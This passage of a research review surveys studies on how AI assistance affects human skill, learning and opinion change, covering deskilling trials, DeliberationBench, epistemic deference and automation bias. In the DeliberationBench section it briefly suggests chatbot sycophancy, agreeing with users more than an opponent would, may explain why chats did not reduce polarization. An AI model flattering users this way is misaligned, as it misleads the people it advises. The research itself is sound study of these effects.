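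| Last three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although the difference in the second experiment could be due to chance.

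The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably larger than the AI's real effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 with the AI, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone saw the AI. Both groups then lost about 12 percent of their members, and the gap shrank to six points. The second and third experiments are good evidence that the AI caused the lower scores.

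These results are weaker evidence that people lost a skill. The control group had spent the session practising and saw the correct solution after every mistake, so the AI group may only have missed some practice. Effort also mattered. Participants earned the same whether they were right or wrong, and there was no penalty for skipping. In each experiment, the difference between the groups in skipping was about half the difference in solving, so skipping could explain up to about half of the lower scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, but they did not test this explanation.

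How people used the AI seemed to matter too. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group's 77. This comparison isn't causal, because people chose how to use the AI. The 12 percent who said they had not used it had much the same experience as the control group, yet they solved 89 percent of the problems. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, though the short test had found no significant difference. The people who asked for answers may also have differed from the others.

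Other randomized studies have not always found a loss. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), access to a language model did not significantly lower scores on a later test, though people who more often asked for complete answers tended to do worse. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews a programming experiment in which AI access reduced people's mastery of an unfamiliar code library, and another study that detected no change in skill.

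### Separating skill from help

A score that someone earns with an AI's help reflects both the person's skill and the AI's. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to separate the two with logic puzzles. Their 124 participants had to put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, continued for 20 minutes during which two of the three groups could ask an AI for help, and then worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost points for each request, 0.1 in one group and 0.18 in the other.

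The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so comparing the groups gives a causal estimate, though an imprecise one because each group had only about 40 people. People with cheap help made 6.7 requests on average, and those with expensive help made 3.3. In the last phase all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the expensive-help group and 92 for the group without AI. From the first phase to the last, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.32 with cheap help and 1.95 without AI, a difference that was only marginally significant.

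To study individual learning, Wu and colleagues used a latent ability model. Ability is "latent" because nobody can observe it directly, so the model infers it from how accurate and how fast a person is:

accuracy = typical accuracy + ability + noise

log of response time = typical log time − ability + noise

These equations apply only to the two phases without AI. Scores from the middle phase play no part in them, so the positions that the AI revealed can't pass for skill. The model then estimates how much each person's ability changed:

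later ability = starting ability + change

change = a + b × starting ability + c × solo share + noise

The solo share is the fraction of time the person spent working on each middle-phase puzzle before asking for help, averaged across puzzles. It is 100 percent for someone who never asked. The number b allows weaker and stronger starters to learn at different rates, and c measures how closely working alone is associated with learning.

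Suppose someone places five of the six objects correctly both before and after the middle phase, but takes 100 seconds the first time and 70 the second. Their accuracy is the same, but the model would estimate a gain in ability because they were faster. If they slowed down because they were bored, the model would treat that as a loss of ability.

Almost everyone's estimated ability rose, and those who started out weaker gained more. People with a higher solo share tended to gain more (c = 0.125, 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.246). Each extra minute of independent work, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent shorter times. When the researchers replaced the solo share with the number of requests, they found no relationship. The timing of requests may therefore matter more than their number. But this is a correlation, and people who enjoy puzzles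 may both think for longer before asking and learn more.

The study also gives a reason not to infer later performance from assisted performance. When the researchers predicted people's final speed from their speed in the middle phase, the prediction was too high for those who had used the AI and too low for those who had not.

### Explaining the position or giving the move

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied what people and an AI wrote to each other during board games. In the larger part of the analysis, 111 people played out a late-game Othello position with advice from GPT-5.5. The researchers gave the model the best move each time, so its advice differed mainly in form. Participants then played two similar positions alone. Their score was the number of discs they held at the end, out of 64.

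People whose AI had more often explained the current state of the board tended to play better alone afterwards (correlation +0.23), while those whose AI had more often named the best move tended to play worse (−0.24). Participants who thought aloud in their own messages also tended to play better later (+0.36), and those who asked for the move tended to play worse (−0.22). One player who thought aloud proposed a square because it looked likely to gain the most pieces, and asked what the AI thought.

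None of these four correlations shows cause and effect. The AI mostly named a move when someone asked for one, so its style of help partly reflects who it was helping. Li and colleagues checked whether people who thought aloud had been better players from the start. Three measures of skill from before the AI was available did not explain the link, but those measures also barely predicted how well people played without any AI, so the check was weak. The researchers did show experimentally that rewording a message as a direct request makes the AI more likely to name a move, but they measured only the AI's next reply, not how people played later.

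A comparison group of 100 people played all three positions without AI. In the first game, people with the AI finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for the comparison group. In the later games, the difference was a quarter of a disc and could easily be due to chance. Within the AI group, those who had done best with help tended to do worse alone (correlation −0.31), so ranking them by their assisted scores would have been a misleading guide to who could play Othello.

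### A school trial

The strongest evidence that assisted scores can mislead comes from classrooms. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like the ChatGPT of the time. A second group used GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but had instructions designed to protect learning. A third group practised without AI.

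During practice, grades were 48 percent higher with GPT Base and 127 percent higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. When the students then took an exam without AI, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17 percent lower than those who had never had access. GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss. But *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) points out that GPT Tutor users did not do significantly better on the exam than students who had practiced without AI, despite their much higher practice grades.

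Because the trial was randomized, the differences in exam results can be attributed to the chatbots. The two chatbots used the same model but had different effects, so an adviser's design can matter as much as its presence. A school that judged them by practice grades would have ranked both above ordinary practice, although one lowered exam results and the other produced no detectable gain. The size of the loss may not apply to newer models or other subjects, and the trial didn't follow students through years of use.

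### Detection rates in colonoscopy

Doctors may lose a skill they already have, unlike the students, who were still learning. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, which the doctors then had on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI during about three months before the introduction with those done without it during about three months after.

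Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations. The drop of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

This result does not establish causation, because everyone moved from the first period to the second at about the same time and anything else that changed could have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The centres with the highest detection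 rates at the start also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when a starting rate is unusually high.

The examinations with AI don't make the cause clear either. After the AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before, though the difference could be due to chance. Detection could have fallen both with and without the AI because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because doctors lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones that matter most for cancer, hardly changed per examination.

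Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and ask for randomized trials. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which teams receive a new tool in random order. Testers could then compare teams that have used the tool for months with teams still waiting for it, with both working unaided in the same season and under the same policies.

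### When people come away more able

An AI can also teach people. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for invented characters. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons for pilates. A contrastive explanation starts from the answer people would probably give, resistance training, and explains that pilates is better because it does more for flexibility. To predict that answer, the researchers trained a second model on choices laypeople had made without help.

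Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 under a randomly assigned condition, then five more alone.

| Help during the 14 questions | Right afterwards, alone |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Recommendation with ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with the likely human answer | 47% |

These figures are adjusted for people's scores on the first five questions. The contrast with the likely answer beat both the ordinary explanation and no AI by statistically significant margins, and because people were randomly assigned, this result is causal. The evidence is weaker that the explanation has to address the person's misconception, because the six-point advantage over a contrast with a random alternative was only marginally significant. Any comparison between two options may provide part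 of the benefit.

While the AI was available, people did about equally well with either kind of explanation. They were right 56 percent of the time with the contrast and 58 percent with the ordinary explanation, and both groups followed 58 percent of the AI's wrong recommendations. The difference appeared only in the later test. Asking participants how competent they felt would not have revealed it, because their answers were unrelated to how much they had learned.

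Evidence from a workplace also suggests lasting gains. Tsipursky discusses the mathematics trial alongside a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose AI suggested replies during live chats. Agents with the AI resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, and the newest and least skilled gained most. When the software failed, agents who had used it remained more productive than they had been before getting it, especially those who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely. This suggests that novices kept what they had learned, though the outages were not a randomized test and the study covered one kind of work at one firm.

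The support agents who followed the AI most closely kept the most of their gains without it, whereas people who copied answers to fraction problems did worst. Tsipursky suggests that agents who use the AI's reply still see how the customer reacts and can learn from it, while students who copy a solution skip the practice. *Verified, not generated* (2026) emphasizes that the support assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents, so it gave novices expertise they lacked. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

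The choice of comparison group may also explain some of the disagreement, because it is easier for an AI to improve on no teaching than on practice with corrections. In the fraction experiments, people without AI could see the correct solution after each mistake, and in the school trial, students without AI had ordinary classroom practice. In the exercise experiment, people without AI had no support. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) also compared AI help with no help, in a randomized experiment with 274 people, and found that hints written by ChatGPT improved learning in mathematics.

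Most of these experiments tested people within minutes, so they can't show whether the gains or losses last. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which AI use did no detectable harm afterwards and modestly helped less-educated participants. The paper calls this "carry over" rather than learning, because the follow-up came immediately and included no new task requiring the same skills.

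### Skills that may not be worth keeping

If an AI is nearly always available, a test without it may measure a skill that people no longer need. Few people, for example, mind being slow at mental arithmetic when they have a calculator.

Suppose someone who never uses AI gets 70 out of 100 questions right. With an AI they get 80, but after long use they would get only 64 alone. If the AI is unavailable for a fraction q of the questions, their average score is

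80 × (1 − q) + 64 × q = 80 − 16q

This average is above 70 as long as the AI is unavailable for less than 62.5 percent of the questions. If it is unavailable for one question in 20, the average is 79.2, so the lost skill lowers it very little. On these numbers, judging the AI by the score of 64 without it would mean rejecting a tool that makes the person better off.

Liu and colleagues reply that some skills matter because others depend on them. An adult may not need to work out fractions by hand, but a child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra. This is a good argument for protecting practice in schools, but it is weaker for experienced workers who already have the more advanced skills.

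Another reply, which also covers experienced workers, is that judging advice is itself a skill. Bastani and colleagues point out that generative AI makes mistakes and its users have to check its output. In the example, suppose the AI alone gets 75 questions right and the person reaches 80 by catching five of its errors. If they lose the knowledge that let them catch those errors, their score with the AI falls to 75 as well. Even with the AI available for 19 questions in 20, their average is then about 74.5, and their advantage over never using AI shrinks from 9.2 points to about 4.5.

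The strength of this reply depends on whether checking an answer takes the same skill as producing it. Someone who has forgotten long division can still check a quotient by multiplying. But a doctor who can no longer spot a flat, pale growth has no similar way to catch one that the AI fails to mark. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* treats error detection as a skill that grows with practice and fades without it, so even a tool that improves checking today could weaken it later if people get too little practice without the tool.

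The experiments on fractions, reading, puzzles and games measured whether people could solve new problems alone, which is only an indirect sign of whether they could catch an AI's mistakes. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* proposes to measure that ability directly, with a delayed test of how well people check AI output. By that measure, someone could fail a test of unaided arithmetic without having lost anything they need, as long as they still noticed when the AI's answer was wrong.

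## The case for judging how people change their minds

The measures described so far score people against correct answers. But many questions that people bring to an adviser have no correct answer to look up, such as whether a country should tax wealth or whether someone should give up a job to care for a parent. An adviser can still change people's minds on such questions, and some researchers and philosophers would judge it by how it does so. On this view, a change of mind is good if the person made it for reasons they would endorse on reflection.

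Suppose two chatbots each persuade someone to support a wealth tax. One explains who would pay and how similar taxes worked elsewhere. The other keeps repeating that most people like the user already support it. Both users end up with the same opinion, but the second would probably be embarrassed to give the chatbot's reason as their own. If we measured only how much people's opinions changed, the two chatbots would get the same score.

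### Deliberative polls as a standard

People's reasons are hard to observe. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, therefore start from a process that they consider a good way to change minds, and compare the influence of chatbots with it. The process is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. It has five steps:

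1. Organizers recruit a random, representative sample of citizens and ask how strongly they support various proposals, from 0 to 10.
2. Participants receive balanced briefing materials.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree with them.
4. They put questions to experts with competing views.
5. They rate the same proposals again.

Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons for treating the resulting changes of opinion as a standard. People who disagree about a wealth tax can still agree that this is a fair way to reconsider it, so nobody has to decide in advance which opinion is right. Participants also learn facts and arguments they would otherwise have missed. Finally, those who change their minds plausibly do so because they recognize reasons they endorse. That last point is an assumption about the polls, as the researchers acknowledge in a blog post, Kroner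 Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*

They used four polls with a total of 2,460 American participants:

| Poll | Subjects used | US participants |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Community Forum (2023) | How AI chatbots should behave | 393 |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | Voting systems and rules | 582 |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | Emission targets and energy sources | 962 |
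| America in One Room (2019) | Taxes and benefits | 523 |

The polls supplied 65 proposals on 12 topics, including proposals to give every adult $1,000 a month and to make chatbots as humanlike as possible. The researchers left out issues such as immigration, where the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

The experiment included 4,088 Americans recruited online. Each person rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout, and they had almost no special instructions. Three-quarters of participants discussed their assigned topic. The rest, the control group, chatted about travel, so that any effect of simply using a chatbot would show up in both groups.

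The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44 percent of the people who had them said their views had changed. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the US policy proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. Part of this movement is noise, since people often give a slightly different rating the second time, but the conversations shifted views significantly compared with the control group.

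To compare the chats with the polls, the researchers calculated the average change on each proposal, so movements in opposite directions cancelled out. The more support a proposal had gained in the polls, the more it tended to gain after the chats. This association was statistically significant for both the US policy proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The control group showed no detectable association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), but it was only a third as large as the discussion group, so an association would have been harder to detect.

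These p-values mean that chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern, but they don't measure how closely the chats matched the polls. Hewitt and colleagues think random error in both the polls and the experiment makes the match look weaker than it is.

Users' ratings were again a poor guide to an adviser's effect. The six models had similar effects on people's views, with no significant overall difference, but participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of the qualities they were asked about, including accuracy and enjoyment.

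The chats differed from the polls on polarization. In the polls, the standard deviation of people's ratings fell by about 0.13 points. After the chats, it rose by 0.11 points on the US policy proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chats (+0.03, p = 0.71).

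Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot may agree with users more than a political opponent would. They did not test this. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved closer together after talking to a sycophantic AI, so sycophancy doesn't always keep people apart.

### What a match with the polls leaves out

A chatbot could move people in the same direction as a poll but for worse reasons, such as the faulty arguments and one-sided accounts that Kroner Dale and colleagues mention. Averages also hide how individuals changed. If average support for a proposal rises by half a point, half the participants may have moved up one point while the others stayed put, or half may have moved up three points while the others moved down two.

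For these reasons, the researchers don't want developers to train models to score well on DeliberationBench, and they don't regard a perfect correlation as ideal. A chatbot with better information than the briefing materials might rightly shift people's views in the opposite direction. They would treat a correlation of zero or below as a reason to investigate, and also test whether a model leaves people with true beliefs and presents different viewpoints fairly.

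The standard also has weaknesses. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and another random sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently. All the data come from Americans, and polls go out of date. Testing each new model requires new participants, so the researchers plan to use simulated users as a first check.

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) also complicates the finding about polarization. It analyzes two large international deliberative polls, including the 2023 Meta forum, each with a control group that only answered the survey twice. In the control groups, opinions became less spread out on all but three of 115 questions. Among people who deliberated, the spread grew on 28 of 71 questions in the 2022 poll and on 4 of 44 in the 2023 poll. Some of the convergence in deliberative polls may therefore come from answering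 the same survey twice, and a chatbot that doesn't bring people's opinions closer together hasn't necessarily influenced them badly.

Goyal and colleagues also measured how much deliberation reordered people. If Ana supports a proposal more than Ben does before the discussion and less than he does afterwards, the two have swapped places. Kendall's tau summarizes this for all possible pairs of participants:

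τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs that swapped) ÷ all pairs

If everyone moves halfway toward the average, the spread of opinion shrinks but τ stays at 1. In the 2022 poll, the typical τ was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for the control group, so about 38 and 35 percent of pairs swapped order. τ was lower for the people who deliberated on 69 of the 71 questions, but the control group swapped nearly as many pairs without deliberating. Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra swaps as evidence that people reconsidered their views instead of moving toward the group, but careless answers would also produce swaps.

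A third poll offers more direct evidence about reasons. Goyal and colleagues had language models rate 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups for how much they supported a proposal, whether they included examples or anecdotes, and whether they added anything new. When a group's average statement was one point more supportive on a 0-to-2 scale, the group's opinion of the proposal rose by 1.60 points more on the 0-to-10 scale. Among people who had said nothing on the subject, the difference was still 1.19 points. The link was stronger in groups that gave more examples and anecdotes, but novelty made no detectable difference.

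This correlation fits the idea that people respond to reasons, but the briefing materials may have changed people's minds before they spoke. A vivid anecdote can also persuade people without being a good reason. The study therefore gives only modest support to the assumption behind DeliberationBench.

### When to defer to a better-informed adviser

Someone may accept advice without weighing its arguments because the adviser is usually right. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good enough reason. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes preemptionism, the view that the verdict of a reliably better adviser should replace a person's own reasons, because mixing in the person's weaker judgment makes the result less accurate. Linda Zagzebski has defended this view for human authorities.

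Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a person gets 70 right, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those. If the person always defers, they get 90 right, but if they overrule the AI on a random half of the disagreements, they get 80. In his principle of epistemic deference, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argues that we should defer to a future superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs would probably be truer than ours on most topics.

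Lange objects that even a very reliable AI may not know something that the user knows, and that its good record may lead the user to assume it has already taken everything into account. If an AI also shapes what people read and hear, they may find it hard to notice that it is misleading them. And an AI that gives a verdict without reasons leaves the user with no understanding of the matter. Lange would have people treat the AI's answer as strong evidence to combine with their own. They would normally defer to a reliable AI, but hold back or reconsider in four situations:

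- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has information that the AI probably didn't consider.

In the example, a person who overruled the AI eight times under these exceptions and was right six times would get 94 questions right. The rule improves on full deference only if people are right more than half the time when they overrule the AI. Preemptionists can reply that people who are free to make exceptions will make too many.

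Under the more demanding principle of epistemic heed, people should reason for themselves as far as possible while paying careful attention to the AI's opinion. They form their own judgment, try to understand the AI's reasoning, compare the two, and lean toward the AI where it is clearly better placed to know. The principle draws on Aristotle's idea that exercising judgment is part of living well, and that people need practice to keep the ability.

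A critic can object that if the AI is right, thinking its answer through takes effort without making the answer any more correct. The reply is that the effort can be good for people, just as walking is good for them when they could drive. This is more convincing when people suffer the consequences of their own mistakes. If a judge insists on reasoning through every sentence when an AI would be fairer, defendants get less fair sentences so that the judge can practice.

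The argument for deference depends on the adviser's record. Purely ethical questions have no answer key from which to compile such a record, so the argument is weakest there. *Limitations of Computational Morality* adds that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible and that machines can have it, assumptions that philosophers still need to examine.

Most real decisions involve both values and facts. Whether a wealth tax is fair is a question of values, but how much money similar taxes have raised is a question of fact. Someone can reasonably trust a well-informed adviser about the revenue and still decide for themselves about fairness. A measure that treated all deference as a failure of reasoning would penalize them for trusting the adviser.

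### An adviser that asks questions

Some philosophers would build an AI that doesn't give verdicts on ethical questions, so that people don't defer to it. Lara and Deckers's *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019) models such an assistant on Socrates, who questioned people to help them work out definitions for themselves. According to *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, the assistant would ask relevant questions, provide information and point out flaws in the user's arguments, without being committed to any ethical theory. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* develops the idea into a chatbot called SocrAI, which would continuously question users to improve their own ability to form moral beliefs.

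If someone is thinking of leaving a job to care for a parent, an AI might ask what the parent wants, who else could help, and whether they would expect a sibling to make the same sacrifice. The person would still make the decision, but the proposal is philosophical and doesn't establish that people would decide better this way.

Such an adviser would not be completely neutral. *AI Moral Enhancement* points out that Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to assess whether a user's judgment is ethically plausible, which requires some ethical content. An adviser can also steer people through its choice of questions. One that asked only how guilty the user would feel about staying in the job would push them to leave.

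In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) agrees that asking questions doesn't by itself protect people's autonomy, by which he means ownership of their judgments. He proposes a stricter standard, under which a person should be able to keep a judgment after considering any question from an appropriate range. He calls this state "erotetic equilibrium," from the Greek for questioning.

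Koralus imagines a hurried customer on a food delivery app who would normally order fish and vegetables and would make the same choice after careful thought. The app asks whether they have seen what is most popular today. Afraid of missing out, they order something else. The question changed their mind, but for a reason they would reject if they stopped to think.

His model for a better adviser is a good philosophy tutor. The tutor's opinion influences which questions come up, but the tutor wants the student to face the main questions and reach a considered view, even if the tutor disagrees with it. A tester could apply the same standard by putting the main objections to people after they receive advice and checking whether they still hold their new opinion. The tester would have to defend the choice of objections, and stubborn people would pass as easily as thoughtful ones.

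Koralus also warns that unlimited questioning leads to indecision. People can't examine every choice, so they need an environment where their quick answers are usually ones they would keep after reflection. Sometimes the adviser has to give the quick answer. Someone with sudden chest pain needs to hear "call an ambulance" and can go through the reasons later.

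## Whether people can tell good advice from bad

The five views first disagree about a factual question, how well people recognize bad advice. If people rarely recognize it, they will adopt the adviser's errors. The adviser's accuracy then matters a great deal, and there is a case for withholding its answers, as the confirmation tree does. If people can recognize bad advice, they may benefit even from an adviser that is often wrong, and it makes more sense to score the joint decision or the information the advice adds. Those who care about how people change their minds rely most on people having this ability, because responding to good reasons requires being able to reject bad ones.

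Advice can mislead people in at least four ways, and a doctor reading a scan with an AI's help could fall into any of them:

- In anchoring, the AI puts the chance of cancer at 70 percent, and the number pulls the doctor's estimate upward whether or not the AI is any good.
- In automation bias, the doctor relies on the machine in place of checking. If the AI marks nothing and the doctor overlooks a visible tumor, that is an error of omission. If the AI marks a harmless shadow and the doctor orders a biopsy, although everything else in the file points the other way, that is an error of commission.
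- In double counting, the doctor and the AI have noticed the same dark patch, but the doctor treats the AI's opinion as fresh evidence.
- In reduced search, the doctor would have compared last year's scan, but doesn't bother once the AI has answered.

Telling the doctor to concentrate harder would help mainly with automation bias. An attentive person can still be vulnerable to anchoring and double counting, and even an ideal reasoner may search less when given advice. The clearest case of anchoring so far is Koehler and Beauregard's experiment, which used human advisers.

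### From cockpits to mammograms

Research on automation bias began with machines much simpler than a chatbot. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people fly a simulated plane with or without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The people without the computer performed better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about cockpit design.

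*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives a less one-sided account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half had an aid that announced the events, but it stayed silent at six and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

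Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. But they responded correctly to 83 of the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, compared with 72 for students without it. Students with the aid thus got about six fewer events right where it failed and about 11 more where it worked, for a total of 89 out of 100 compared with 84. At those rates, an aid that failed on more than about one event in five would have done more harm than good.

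A second experiment tried several remedies on 144 students. Adding another crew member made no detectable difference, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no clear effect on omissions.

Professionals make these errors too. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The AI suggested the correct category for each of the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but some of its suggestions for the other 40 were wrong. According to HealthDay News (2023), radiologists at every level of experience were prone to automation bias. Each suggestion was a grade on a standard scale of suspicion, so anchoring may also have contributed, and the study's design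 can't separate the two effects.

RSNA (2023) reported that the team next wanted to track radiologists' eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 percent. Readers also looked at the images less often and for less time. So at least part of the problem was in how they searched, before they had anything to weigh against the AI's suggestion.

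### Questions chosen so that the AI was wrong

People can ask a chatbot about almost anything, including things they know nothing about. When people know nothing about a question, it may be sensible for them not to answer it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline to answer when an AI offers them an answer.

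Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, so language models tend to invent them. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question, and the researchers decided at random who had access to the AI.

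In the first experiment, people could query the model live, and about one request in ten failed. The second experiment replaced the live model with wrong answers it had given earlier. The last three experiments also paid some people for accuracy. These people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In the fifth experiment, people saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

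| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second (310) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third (812), unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (843), unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (853), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
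| Fifth, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every experiment, people almost stopped answering "I don't know" when they had the AI. Across the three unpaid comparisons that recorded accuracy, people with the AI were right 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for people without it. Only the third experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Confidence rose from 38 to 74 among people paid for accuracy and from 30 to 76 among the others.

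The fifth experiment shows where the extra errors came from. Out of 100 questions, unpaid people without the AI declined 35, got 27 right and 38 wrong. Those with the AI declined 1, got 7 right and 92 wrong. Of the 54 additional wrong answers, 34 replaced an "I don't know" and 20 replaced a right answer, so some people gave up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

Payment helped a little. In the third and fourth experiments, people who could earn or lose money asked the AI less often, for example 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. They were right more often, and in the last two experiments they also declined to answer more often. The researchers had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no sign of this. Under the payment rule, people should answer only when they are more than 50 percent sure. In the fifth experiment, the paid group without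 AI got slightly more answers wrong than right, losing about 70 cents per 100 questions. With the AI, the loss was about $6.50.

Following the AI may have been sensible even though it was nearly always wrong, because people had no way of knowing that someone had picked the questions to defeat it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the AI's errors rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but that depends on what people could have known. Nobody told them the right answers, so they couldn't learn along the way that the AI was unreliable. Hullman and colleagues found the same weakness in many earlier studies. The unpaid groups also had little reason to decline, because there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

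Giving people deliberately wrong advice shows how much damage an error does once it reaches them, and how poorly their confidence indicates that the advice is wrong. It can't show whether having the AI makes people worse off in general, because that depends on how often the AI is wrong. The researchers checked three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

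### Mixing right and wrong answers

An experiment that mixes right and wrong advice can measure both how much right advice helps people and how much wrong advice hurts them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and 121 worked alone. For each puzzle, hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

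People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, but when they did, they gave its answer 93 percent of the time if it was right and 80 percent if it was wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

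Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender," meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own judgment. Their figures show people's answers but not how much they thought before answering, so someone who reached the tempting answer alone and then saw the chatbot agree would look the same as someone who copied it.

The two accuracy rates make it possible to estimate when the chatbot would help on balance. If it is right on a share p of the puzzles, people with access solve

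71.0 × p + 31.5 × (1 − p) percent

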